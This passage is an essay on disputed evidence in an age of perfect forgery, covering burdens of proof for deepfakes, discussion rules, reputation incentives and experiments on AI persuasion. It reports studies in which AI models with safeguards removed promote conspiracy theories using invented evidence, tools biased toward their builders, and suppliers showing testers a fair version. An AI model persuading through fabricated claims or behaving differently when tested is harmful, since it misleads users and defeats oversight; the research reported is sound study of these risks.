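Ellis should have to prove the bribe. Otherwise any officer who couldn't disprove an accusation would lose office. Who should have to prove whether the recording is genuine is a harder question. If the treasurer had to prove it fake, any innocent officer without an alibi would lose to a perfect fake. If Ellis had to prove it genuine as soon as the treasurer called it fake, a guilty officer could get almost any recording excluded just by making that claim.

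A guilty person can benefit from claiming that real evidence is forged. Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, the law professors who named this benefit the liar's dividend, observed that it grows as the public learns more about deepfakes, so campaigns to warn people about forgery also make false denials more believable.

The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether such denials work on voters. In five survey experiments, they gave more than 15,000 American adults stories about real misconduct by politicians, followed by responses the politicians might have made. Dismissing a story as misinformation won a politician more support than apologising or staying silent. This worked against written reports but largely failed against video. The experiments took place before 2024, when people had less reason to doubt a video, so the same denial might work better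 for a guilty treasurer today.

A denial can also be useful without convincing anyone. In *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, Dashti (2026) points out that it may delay a trial, force the other side to hire experts and give supporters something to repeat. Dashti calls an objection that AI may have generated or altered an item of evidence "synthetic doubt", and proposes a three-stage procedure for the International Criminal Court, which tries war crimes and similar offences.

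The side offering the item first explains where it came from, how it was collected and stored, and any AI processing they know of. The amount of detail should depend on how much the case relies on the item. The other side must then give a concrete reason for doubt, such as a missing original, conflicting versions or a gap in the record of custody. A general claim that videos can be faked isn't enough. If the reason is good enough, the judges choose a proportionate response. They can order disclosure of files, hear an expert, ask for supporting evidence, give the item less weight or, in rare cases, exclude it.

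The court's founding treaty forbids placing any burden of rebuttal on the accused, so Dashti has to show that the second stage doesn't impose one. The accused must give a reason for objecting but need not prove anything, and the prosecution must meet the same test when it challenges defence evidence. If the accused gives no adequate reason, the judges still have to decide how much weight to give the item. Dashti compares this to the existing rule that a defendant must give notice of an alibi, which doesn't require him to prove his innocence. The argument depends on access to the evidence, because an accused person can't point to odd metadata in a file that only the prosecutor holds. Dashti would therefore have judges order disclosure before they reject an objection as too vague.

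The court's 2017 arrest warrant for Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, relied on social media videos of executions. Under Dashti's procedure, a defendant in his position couldn't object merely that such videos are easy to fake, but he could object that the originals were missing. The lack of signed credentials would not count against the videos, since phones in 2017 didn't produce them. The court has not yet ruled on a fully argued objection of this kind.

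### The American draft rules

In US federal courts, a party offering a recording currently needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find it authentic. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which proposes changes to those courts' evidence rules, has a working draft of a stricter test, Rule 901(c), printed in Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. Under the draft, an opponent who alleges that an item is an AI fake must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it is. The party offering the item must then show that it is more likely than not authentic.

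The treasurer could fare very differently under the two proposals. She can point to an unknown sender, a missing original and the lack of any supporting witness. Dashti lists reasons much like these as enough to justify closer scrutiny. They show that the recording is unproven, but a judge might well hold that they aren't evidence of fabrication. If the fake is perfect, she can get such evidence only from outside the recording, for example by proving that she was in hospital at the time. An innocent person who spent that day alone at home might never get past the first step. The association would do better to use Dashti's lower threshold, because its members have no other rules to protect them from an anonymous file.

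Both schemes would stop someone from attacking recordings in general, and American courts already do this to some extent. Furman cites a 2019 appeal in which the judges agreed that a jury shouldn't see a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected it to the messages in the case. In another case, a court overturned a judgment for the defence because its lawyer had called the plaintiff's videos "manufactured" without any basis.

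The American draft, Rule 901(c), may never take effect. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) describes it as prepared but not approved, and in May the committee decided that courts didn't need it yet. The committee had consulted a survey of nearly 1,000 judges (Overley, 2026, *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*), and only fifteen reported having dealt with deepfake issues. It intends to keep a finished text ready in case the problem grows.

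A second draft, Rule 707, concerns evidence that everyone agrees came from AI, such as a program's comparison of two artworks. It could apply to software used to analyse the treasurer's voice, but not to the recording itself. After mixed public comments, the committee rewrote the draft to ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system works, then postponed it too. The Judicial Conference's *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026) includes neither draft, but invites comments on other evidence rules until February 2027.

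The lawyers' group LCJ notes in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* that the committee scheduled a symposium for October to discuss whether it needs either rule. That month, OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could challenge American courts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026). But Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving towards shelving the project. By contrast, Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the province had draft civil rules on both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, with the text due in November.

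The fifteen judges are weaker evidence than they seem. A judge who has admitted a perfect fake doesn't know it, so a survey can count only the fakes that somebody suspected. The same is true of published decisions. When Diamantis and colleagues searched a database of American cases in September 2024, they found only twenty that mentioned deepfakes, and no reported case in which a court had found that evidence in the record was a deepfake.

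### Requiring a second source

Scotland reduces the danger of relying on one convincing witness by requiring corroboration. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, quotes a textbook on the principle that one person's testimony can't prove a crucial fact in a Scottish criminal case without support from a second, independent source. Under a similar rule, the association couldn't remove an officer on the basis of a single recording, and a second recording from the same sender wouldn't count as another source.

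Ali measured the benefits and drawbacks of applying such a rule to software by running five detection methods on 200 AI-generated and 200 genuine pictures.

| Methods that must agree | AI pictures caught | Genuine pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One | 98% | 28% |
| Two | 91.5% | 2% |
| Three | 69% | 0% |

Requiring a second method to agree removed most of the false alarms and let few extra fakes through, because the methods tended to make different mistakes. Requiring a third to agree let many more through. The pictures all came from one generator and nobody had designed them to fool these detectors, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the methods would catch a determined forger.

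If the association follows this rule, some guilty officers will escape, because people usually arrange bribes in private and, if they are careful, may leave no second source. The association might accept this when deciding whether to remove someone from office, but require less evidence before ordering an audit, which does little harm to an honest treasurer.

### When a hearing isn't enough

A hearing can't prevent harm that forged evidence has already done. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the draft American rules, describes a Texas case in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material convincing enough for a federal indictment. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed without a public explanation, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstructing justice. Nobody has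 established that he used AI. According to Brinsa, nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination exposed him, and the rule-makers heard of the case because one judge mentioned it in the survey.

An adversarial trial can't test the evidence in a case that never reaches trial, as this one didn't. Grand juries hear only the prosecution before they indict, and most accusations outside court never get a hearing at all. The members had all received the treasurer's recording before anyone could question it. A panel that meets after members have made up their minds may reach the right answer too late, so as soon as a recording appears, the committee should ask members to wait for the panel's findings.

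Hearings also take much longer than forgery. Authenticating a single file may require the original device, platform records, laboratory work and an expert witness. If each inquiry takes the committee five weeks and each forgery takes an afternoon, ten forged recordings will occupy the committee for almost a year. Following Dashti's principle of proportion, the committee can save time by ignoring recordings that wouldn't change the outcome even if they were genuine, and closely investigating only those that would.

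The remaining weakness is that Diamantis and colleagues rely on the two sides to find the facts that expose a lie, which works best when both have the time and money to look. Suppose the treasurer is a volunteer with a full-time job, while a rival roofing firm is paying for Ellis's lawyer. With good help, she might have a nine in ten chance of finding the proof that the other roofer was uninsured, but only a three in ten chance alone. A panel that removes treasurers whenever they fail to find such proof would wrongly remove seven in ten honest treasurers who had no help, compared with one in ten of those who had it.

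Penalties for lying won't make up the difference. Diamantis and colleagues acknowledge that perjury prosecutions are infrequent, and the harshest penalty the association can impose on a lying member is expulsion. The association can make the contest more equal by having the panel collect the bank, phone and contract records itself and give both sides copies. It can also pay for one expert who answers questions from both sides. If the treasurer still can't produce a document, the panel should ask how hard it would have been for her to get it before counting its absence against her.

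## Setting rules for discussion

Before any panel meets, the members will have argued about the recording for weeks, on the association's online forum, over the phone and in the car park. Nobody presides over those conversations, and the manipulator may be taking part in them. The association can still set rules for how its members make and answer claims. The case for treating such rules as the main safeguard against deception runs in four steps:

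1. The members cannot pick out the manipulator. He could be any of them, and honest members may be repeating his story.
2. Conduct rules, which govern how people make and answer claims, bind everyone whatever their motives, so the members can enforce them without picking anyone out.
3. Some conduct rules cost truthful people less than they cost deceitful ones.
4. A group that keeps those rules therefore gains some protection from deception without having to detect it.

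The second step answers the objection that nobody can enforce a ban on undetectable forgeries. The members don't know whether the recording is real, but they can all see whether Ellis has explained how he got it.

The third step is harder to establish, because almost any rule will also discourage some honest people. Suppose 20 honest members and one manipulator would each make an accusation this year. A new rule deters two of the honest members and has a 50% chance of deterring the manipulator. On average, the association loses four honest accusations for each false one it prevents, so the rule is worth having only if a false accusation does more than four times as much harm as an honest one does good. If the rule were just as likely to deter an honest member as the manipulator, the harm would have to be more than 20 times the good.

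### Methods that favour whoever is right

*Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, a 2017 essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, defends a version of the third step. Alexander calls a way of winning disputes an "asymmetric weapon" if it works better for people who are right. Violence isn't asymmetric, because a punch does the same damage whether or not the person throwing it is right. Neither is film, because a health agency can make a moving documentary about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos and whose life was saved by tobacco-funded research. With methods like these, Alexander writes, "the best you can hope for is to win by coincidence." He argues that logical debate is asymmetric because, done properly, it can prove only true things.

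Alexander admits that debate is slow and wins only partial victories, but he expects a small advantage to build up. Suppose members discuss whether the treasurer is guilty in many separate conversations, and the side that is right has a 55% chance of winning each one. That side will win most of 101 conversations 84% of the time, and most of 1,001 conversations 99.9% of the time. These figures assume that the conversations are independent, which they aren't if they all start from the same forged recording.

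He also sets demanding conditions. The two people must address each other, must both have chosen to take part, and must accept that they could be wrong. They must stick to an agreed subject, with no audience judging who wins. A manipulator won't be open to correction, and the others can't tell. This matters less than it seems to, because the debate only has to inform the members who listen, not persuade the manipulator.

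Alexander tells a story to show why opponents might accept the same method. Sally is a psychiatrist whose patient believes that he is the psychiatrist and she is the patient. She can't force him to take medication, because he is a powerful politician who might have her committed instead. She therefore suggests that they both take it, and he agrees because he thinks it will cure her. Whoever is ill recovers, and they never had to settle who that was. (Half the time, Alexander adds, it is Sally.)

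The story fits people who are sincerely mistaken better than it fits a manipulator, who knows the rules are aimed at him and will only pretend to accept them. But pretending takes effort and preparation, and if he openly refuses the rules, he will have to explain why.

### Methods that favour whoever is wrong

*Asymmetric weapons*, a glossary entry on the reasoning forum LessWrong, records Davis Kingsley's warning that some methods favour the wrong side. A rule against displays of emotion could do this, since a hired manipulator will probably stay calmer than a falsely accused treasurer. If the side that is right has a 45% chance of winning each conversation, it has a 16% chance of winning most of 101 conversations, and more discussion will lower that chance further.

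Alexander came to share the worry. In *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), he recalls thinking at fifteen that minimum wages helped the poor, at twenty that they hurt the poor, and at twenty-five that they probably helped. By thirty he had found large reviews and surveys of economists supporting both views, and was confused. If the easy arguments on a question mostly favour one side and the hard ones favour the other, people may move away from the truth as they study the question, until they have studied it a great deal. He calls such questions epistemic traps.

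A manipulator can set a rule for discussion by choosing what the members discuss. It takes a minute to show that the treasurer overruled the surveyor, but much longer to establish that the other roofer had no insurance, which is the fact that reversed the panel's view. Members who discussed the subject for only ten minutes would have been better off not discussing it.

Alexander also notices that people often can't explain sound choices. He hates making phone calls, but could never justify this to his parents, so he had to make them. He thinks a psychiatrist could easily argue autistic patients into admitting that their repetitive movements do them no good, although the movements seem to help them. A member who knows the treasurer well may likewise feel that she would never have talked that way, without being able to say why. If the association listens only to people who can give reasons,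 it will ignore that member and listen to the manipulator, who will have prepared his reasons in advance.

The format of a discussion matters too, because on Twitter the shorter argument wins whether or not it is right. Alexander wants to pay members of Congress $1 million a year, which he estimates would add only $2 to each person's taxes and might attract better candidates. He expects to lose that argument on Twitter, where an opponent only has to ask why he wants to take money from poor single mothers and give it to politicians.

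He still sees a use for reasoning. He advises understanding traditions before discarding them, testing changes on a small scale, and leaving unpopular opinions alone for a while in case their supporters find a better way to defend them. For the association, this means trying new rules in one committee first and giving an accused officer time for a long answer. The third step still works despite his doubts, but only for groups with the time and patience to get past the easy arguments.

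### Six rules and how to get round them

Writers on LessWrong, who often call themselves rationalists, have tried to identify which rules help discussion. Duncan Sabien's *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* lists habits that Sabien noticed in about a dozen people he thought unusually good at discussion. Rob Bensinger's *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* (2023) is an alternative list that overlaps with Sabien's. The six rules below draw on these lists and on arguments from the same community.

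Members should give the reasons that actually convinced them. Sabien asks people to separate what they observed from what they inferred, and to say what caused their beliefs. Suppose 12 members say on the forum that the treasurer is corrupt. If each has to say why, the others may learn that 11 have only heard the recording and the twelfth has only talked to one of them. This makes it harder to pass off one piece of evidence as 12. The manipulator also has a harder time hiding behind the retired schoolteacher, because she has to say who sent her the message. But the manipulator can invent a reason for his own belief, since nobody can check what convinced him. He can also leave a forgery where an honest member will find it, and she will then explain truthfully why she believes it.

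Insinuation is one of the easiest ways to damage somebody. "There are questions about the roof contract" can't be shown to be false, so anyone can say it without risk. A rule that people make their claims checkable would require an accuser to say, for instance, that the treasurer overpaid by £9,000, which a surveyor could then investigate. Numbers also prevent false agreement. Sabien describes a group that agreed there was "a very real chance" of something, although one person meant 20% and another meant 80%. Sabien lets people make claims they can't support as long as they admit it, so the member with the unexplained doubt can still speak. A manipulator can satisfy the rule with carefully selected true facts, or with claims that nobody can check until after the vote.

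Someone whose accusation fails can always switch to another. If the contractor's prices turn out to be fair, the accuser can complain instead that the contractor is the treasurer's friend. Asking people to say beforehand what would change their minds makes switching more awkward. Rationalists call such a point a crux, and Bensinger advises people to concentrate on cruxes. Suppose Ellis says he will drop the charge if the phone company has no record of the call. If there is no record and he persists, everyone will notice. A manipulator can get around this by naming a test he is sure to pass. He might promise to withdraw the charge if an analyst finds that the voice isn't the treasurer's, knowing that a perfect fake will match hers. The treasurer should therefore be allowed to propose tests as well.

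Suppose a member suggests waiting for the bank's records, and someone replies that she is defending corruption. He has replaced her argument with a straw man, one that is easier to attack. Members can stop this by insisting that everyone answer the argument actually made, if necessary after restating it to the other person's satisfaction. They don't have to decide whether he did it on purpose. Sabien doubts that even a fifth of the cases he has met were deliberate. But a careful manipulator will restate her argument perfectly and then reply at length to its least important part. He can justify this with Bensinger's advice that people should be free to address a single point without taking on the rest.

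A rule against suppressing truths because of their consequences protects people who bring bad news. Suppose a member finds that the hall fund is £30,000 short, and an officer tells her to keep quiet because donors will leave and the hall will suffer. He assumes the fund is in good hands, which her discovery puts in doubt. He also replaces a question an accountant can settle, whether money is missing, with one nobody can settle, whether she is disloyal. Members can still consider consequences when they write the rules. For example, they might agree never to publish each other's medical records, so that nobody has to argue about the harm in each case.

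The manipulator can exploit this rule by releasing a stream of true, damaging facts about the treasurer and accusing anyone who objects of a cover-up. Bensinger's rule against ever steering others towards less accurate beliefs would forbid this. But to enforce it, the members would have to detect what the speaker was trying to do, which they were hoping to avoid. They could instead require anyone who publishes extracts to say how much material he searched and what he left out. He might lie about that too, but he would then have made a definite claim that somebody else may be able to contradict.

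Finally, people should correct their errors publicly, and others should let them. Sabien points out that someone gains nothing by withdrawing a clumsy first version if people go on attacking her for it. The rule makes it more embarrassing to leave a refuted claim in circulation. But a manipulator who accuses the treasurer the evening before a vote and apologises the morning after has followed the rule and could still influence the vote. Sabien accepts that such leniency will let a few more people "get away with it" for a while, and thinks this is better than discouraging everyone from thinking aloud. That trade-off is sensible on a forum where discussion continues indefinitely, but the association has to finish its discussion by the vote. The members should at least send each correction to everyone who received the original claim, and keep a public list of corrections.

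If each of these six rules stopped a fifth of attempts at manipulation, and they worked independently, together they would stop 74%. In practice one trick can defeat several of them. A manipulator who makes a false accusation on the eve of the vote gets round the rules about checkable claims, changing one's mind and correcting errors. The association could postpone the vote whenever a late accusation arrives, but then anybody with a fake recording could delay it. It would be safer to vote on schedule and let the panel order a second vote if the accusation turns out to be false.

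Rules also need people to enforce them. *Should LW have an official list of norms?* argues that writing rules down lets ordinary members and moderators appeal to the same standard. Anyone on the forum could then ask "What did you see yourself?" without seeming to call the speaker a liar.

### Bad faith, manners and exhaustion

Some rationalists object that rules like these are made for a philosophy club, where nobody gains much by winning. The rules offer little guidance on dealing with people who deliberately confuse an issue because they have money at stake. Sabien tells readers to behave as if others are seeking the truth too, and to give them two more chances than they otherwise would, because misunderstandings far outnumber cases of bad faith. That may not hold among people competing for an £80,000 roofing contract, even if it holds on a forum.

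Members can allow for the difference. Suppose that 10% of honest people and 60% of manipulators would repeat a claim after someone had refuted it. In a group where one person in 100 is a manipulator, someone who repeats a refuted claim is still only about 6% likely to be one. Among people with a financial interest, of whom perhaps one in five is a manipulator, the figure is 60%. The calculation also supports Sabien's patience on the forum. If someone from the first group repeats a refuted claim on both extra chances too, and the three occasions are independent, the figure rises from 6% to 69%.

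Courts don't assume good faith, but if the association talks like a court, members who hear the word "fraud" will defend themselves instead of examining the evidence. Members need a way to say that the process behind a claim is unreliable without proving that anybody meant to deceive. For example, they can say, "All three valuations came from firms that the contractor recommended," which anyone can check. Bensinger notes that his rule about goodwill doesn't require assuming that others are honest.

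The lists also mix rules of reasoning with good manners, and critics want to know how each rule follows from the laws of probability. Some rules follow easily, such as the rule that claims should be checkable. If a claim fits whatever happens, every observation has a likelihood ratio of 1, so no evidence can support it. Civility is harder to derive, since a rude group can still reach the right answer, and a hearing can produce useful results even if the two sides dislike each other. A LessWrong reviewer complained that *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* doesn't justify many of its rules.

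Defenders of civility can reply that people who feel insulted stop weighing evidence and start defending their side. This is probably truer of some groups than of others. The association can therefore adjust its manners to the group and be stricter about rules that are easier to keep for a person who is right than for a person who is wrong. Sabien's list doesn't establish which rules these are, because he based it on people whose style he admired and did not compare how often they were right.

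For volunteers, the most worrying objection to these rules is that a manipulator can use them to wear honest people out. Suppose he asks the treasurer 12 questions about her sources, definitions and exact words. If each takes him a minute to write and her 40 minutes to answer properly, he uses up eight hours of her time with 12 minutes of his own. If she stops replying, he announces that she has failed to refute him. He would need even less time if software wrote the questions.

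Sabien acknowledges that good discussion takes energy. He says nobody has to do the work at any particular moment, and advises people who can't spare the energy to say nothing. But in a dispute with a manipulator, the honest people may fall silent first. The members can protect them by agreeing that an unanswered question proves nothing, answering each question once in a public document, and asking anyone who demands more to say which answer would change his mind. These limits will sometimes frustrate a member with a real question, but she can take it to the panel.

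### What a reputation can deter

The rules will protect the association only if people have a reason to follow them. Some people don't want to lie. For others, the reason has to be what they would lose if the members found out they had broken the rules.

Like the penalty for a lying analyst, a reputation deters a lie only if exposure is likely enough. The chance of exposure must be greater than the value of the lie divided by the value of the reputation. If a lie is worth 10 to the person who tells it and his reputation is worth 100, the chance of exposure must be above 10%.

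| Value of the reputation | Chance of exposure needed to deter a lie worth 10 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | More than 1% |
| 100 | More than 10% |
| 20 | More than 50% |
| 10 or less | No chance is high enough |

If nobody can ever discover the lie, p is zero and no reputation is valuable enough to deter it. An anonymous sender has no reputation to lose unless someone identifies him. Delay also helps liars. If a liar would be exposed only after he had left the association, when he cared half as much about what the members thought, the 10% in the table would become 20%.

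Even a lie backed by an undetectable forgery can be exposed, though. An accomplice may confess, or a hospital's records may contradict the recording. To expose the liar, members have to discover that the claim was false and trace it to him. If they have a 60% chance of discovering the lie and then a 15% chance of tracing it, p, the chance of exposing him, is 9% and the lie is worth telling. A rule that everyone must say where they got a story might double the chance of tracing it. That would raise p to 18%, and the lie would no longer be worth telling. This is a better argument for the rule than the hope that a manipulator will follow it, because honest members who follow it help to trace him even if he doesn't.

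Forgery can also make exposure a weaker deterrent. A liar can say that the evidence against him is fake, and if the members believe him half the time, p falls from 18% to 9%. An honest person's enemies can also forge evidence that he lied. Suppose honest people have a 10% chance of losing their reputations this way. Telling a lie then raises the risk only from 10% to 18%, which adds an expected loss of 8, so lying is worthwhile again. Deterrence depends on how much more likely the members are to condemn a liar than an honest person, so condemning more people indiscriminately doesn't strengthen it.

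Rules of discussion can make lies easier to trace and reputations more valuable, but the members also need facts that the manipulator can't control, or they will never learn that he lied. The claim that rules are the main safeguard is therefore too strong without that qualification. Rules have the least effect on the person who made the recording if he never speaks to the members under his own name.

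### Tools to make honesty pay

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, hopes that software can change these incentives for a whole society. Its *Design Sketches* (2025) contrasts two states a community might settle into. In a high-honesty equilibrium, most public information from people who aren't anonymous is essentially honest, and others think suspected lies are worth investigating. In a low-honesty equilibrium, lying is so common that hardly anyone bothers to punish it.

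Honest and dishonest communities might both last because liars expect to lose different amounts in each. Suppose the honest community exposes 30% of liars, and each exposed liar loses a reputation worth 100. A liar there expects to lose 30, so a lie that gains him 10 isn't worth telling. If the dishonest community exposes only 5%, and a reputation there is worth 20, he expects to lose 1, so the same lie is worth telling. If perfect fakes then reduce exposure in the honest community to 8%, the expected loss there falls to 8, and the lie becomes worth telling there too. As lying becomes more common, people may stop expecting honesty from anyone, which makes each liar's reputation worth less and lying even more attractive.

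Forethought proposes five tools that might help make or keep a community honest. All of them have limits when the manipulator can forge evidence perfectly.

| Tool | What it would do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Community notes for everything | Add context that a broad range of readers find helpful, anywhere online | Readers may not know that an item is false |
| Rhetoric highlighting | Flag loaded language, selective quotation and misused citations | A forged recording needs no rhetoric |
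| Reliability tracking | Score public figures on their past claims, predictions and promises | Anonymous senders have no past record |
| Epistemic virtue evals | Test AI systems for bias, flattery and manipulation | The tests cover the AI system, not the evidence people give it |
| Provenance tracing | Follow a claim back to its original evidence | The original evidence may be forged |

Reliability tracking comes closest to changing the exposure calculation, because people who know others will look up their record have more to lose. How well it would work depends on what it scores. Forethought suggests comparing factual claims with primary sources, but an honest person may get a bad score if someone has forged those sources. Predictions and promises are safer to score. For example, if the treasurer promised to finish the roof by October, the members can go and look at it. The association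 could begin by publishing a list of each candidate's promises and predictions.

Some of this would be affordable. Forethought estimated that, at late-2025 prices, writing a note on a tweet-length item would cost 1 to 10 cents. A forum with 50 such posts a day could check them all for 50 cents to $5 a day. Checking the rhetoric in everything one person reads would cost more. Forethought's example uses 3 million tokens (the fragments of text that AI systems process) for an hour's reading, which would cost at least $1 and possibly hundreds of dollars.

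Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* is optimistic about provenance, which one of its scenarios treats as hard to fake. The AI-generated picture that passed as an unedited phone photograph in August 2026 suggests that provenance can be faked, at least with current cameras. Tracing is still useful for showing when 40 posts about the treasurer all go back to one anonymous file.

### Who controls the tools

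A manipulator who can't beat a trusted tool may try to control one instead. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes how someone with an agenda could build a tool that looks neutral and use it to influence its users. They might find it hard to leave, because a popular tool can keep recommending itself and disparaging its rivals. Forethought calls this trust lock-in and regards it as the central danger for tools that judge what is misinformation. As AI takes over more of the development work, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build such a tool, including people with poor editorial judgement or bad intentions.

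Where a good answer is hard to define, developers may train an AI tool on answers that users find satisfying, and unintentionally make it persuasive instead of accurate. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* adds that people may trust information from AI too little as well as too much. A manipulator could exploit either mistake. If he can't take control of a good tool, he can spread doubts about it, and Forethought expects some people to use AI to do this.

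Forethought proposes making the tools open to inspection, so that people who disagree about a tool can examine how it works and measure what it does. Organisations that can't afford to build tools could publish tests of other people's. Auditors can be corrupt too, but a second auditor can repeat the first one's test, because testing software, unlike testing a blood sample, doesn't use it up.

The association could run a simple test of this kind, which Forethought calls a flip test. Before using an AI system to summarise the dispute, members give it the treasurer's denial and ask whether it sounds evasive. They then give it the same words under her rival's name. If the answers consistently differ, the system is biased towards one of them. Members should use ordinary accounts and repeat the test unannounced during the campaign, because a dishonest supplier could give known testers a fair version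 and everyone else a slanted one.

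## Checking whether open discussion favours true claims

The case for rules of discussion depends on true claims having some advantage in argument. Without that advantage, more discussion won't help a group and may hurt it. Researchers have started to measure the advantage, mostly by having AI systems argue, because the same software can argue either side of a question thousands of times with equal skill.

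### What makes an AI persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment, which measured persuasion but not whether the persuader was right. AI models talked to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, each model arguing for an assigned opinion. The researchers then measured agreement with that opinion on a 100-point scale and compared participants with a control group who had no such conversation. Models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points. Instructions to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, more than instructions to tell stories or appeal to moral values. Adapting the argument to the individual added less than one point.

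People seem to respond to the quantity of evidence. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the models' accuracy tended to fall as they became more persuasive. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points. In those conditions, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of those claims were inaccurate.

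The false claims may not be why people were persuaded. A model told to make things up was no more persuasive than the same model given the usual instruction to use facts. This is only weakly reassuring, because the instruction to make things up raised the share of inaccurate claims by just 2.5 percentage points. And if false claims persuade about as well as true ones, listeners aren't telling them apart. Newer models may be able to persuade without losing accuracy. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested one that made almost three times as many claims per message, 95.7% of which passed the study's accuracy threshold. It also found that the chatbot was less persuasive when its intent to persuade was disclosed.

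These experiments concerned political opinions, so they can't show whether the side that is right has an advantage. The participants were also paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-heavy political conversations with a machine. Even so, a member who brings 20 claims about the roof contract will probably persuade more people than one who brings three, and software can supply the 20. The member with three may not be able to make up the difference by speaking well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI using this fact-heavy approach was more persuasive than human experts, who included coached elite debaters.

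### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Conspiracy theories allow a more direct test, because most of them are false. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to refute that evidence, while a control group talked to it about something else. On a 100-point scale, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. The effect persisted two months later. A follow-up with 1,297 people, *Just the facts*, varied the conversations in eight ways and found that most changes made little difference.

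The journal *Science* has since published an expression of concern about the 2024 article. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had screened participants inconsistently and that an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data in September 2026, covering 2,044 people, and belief still fell by about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also says, in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students reproduced the finding in two independent experiments.

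The AI in that study could draw on decades of published rebuttals, but the members have just received a recording and don't yet have the bank's records. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments closer to their situation, run within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump (472 people) and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk (1,042 people). Talking to the AI lowered belief in a conspiracy by about 7 points compared with talking about something else, and by about 6 compared with reading a list of the known facts. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI argued less from evidence and more from the need for caution, and it asked more open questions. An honest member can also urge caution and ask open questions before the facts are known.

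In all of these experiments, the AI argued against a conspiracy theory. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI claims checked in the 2024 study as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The experiments therefore show that true arguments can change minds, but not that false ones would have failed.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran the missing comparison with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued either for or against it. Fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false.

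| Model and instructions | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to invent evidence | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, allowed to invent evidence | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4, allowed to invent evidence | +20.9 | −18.5 |

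When the AI could lie, truth had no consistent advantage. In the first experiment, participants whose AI argued for the conspiracy also thought its arguments were stronger, and their trust in AI rose more. Requiring accuracy restored truth's advantage, partly because the model failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to do so using only accurate arguments. A review found that it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts.

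Without any instruction to be accurate, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. A manipulator would use a different model. The association can still insist on accuracy from any AI it uses, which protects members from being misled by their own summariser but not by the manipulator's.

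Arguments for the truth did better on other measures. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The gap was wider when people wrote a mock social media post and said whether they would share it. In the last experiment, arguing against a theory cut the share of people who would publicly support it by 23.9 percentage points, averaged over the four models. Arguing for a theory raised that share by at most 8.8 points, which could have been chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people may be more careful with claims they might have to answer for. If so, the association should ask members to make accusations under their own names, because a member who half believes a rumour may hesitate to sign it.

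### Debates before a less informed judge

In these conversations nobody argued for the other side. AI researchers hope that people could use debate to supervise systems more capable than themselves, so they have studied debates in which one AI argues for each answer and a judge who knows less than either decides between them. The panel hearing Ellis and the treasurer is in much the same position as this judge.

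*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people and ten unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects. About half the judges were deliberately given the wrong general belief about the subject at the start. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers to a specific question, in three turns of at most 100 words each. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When judges instead questioned a single AI arguing for one answer, which was sometimes the wrong one, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Hearing an opposing argument therefore seems to help people judge more accurately.

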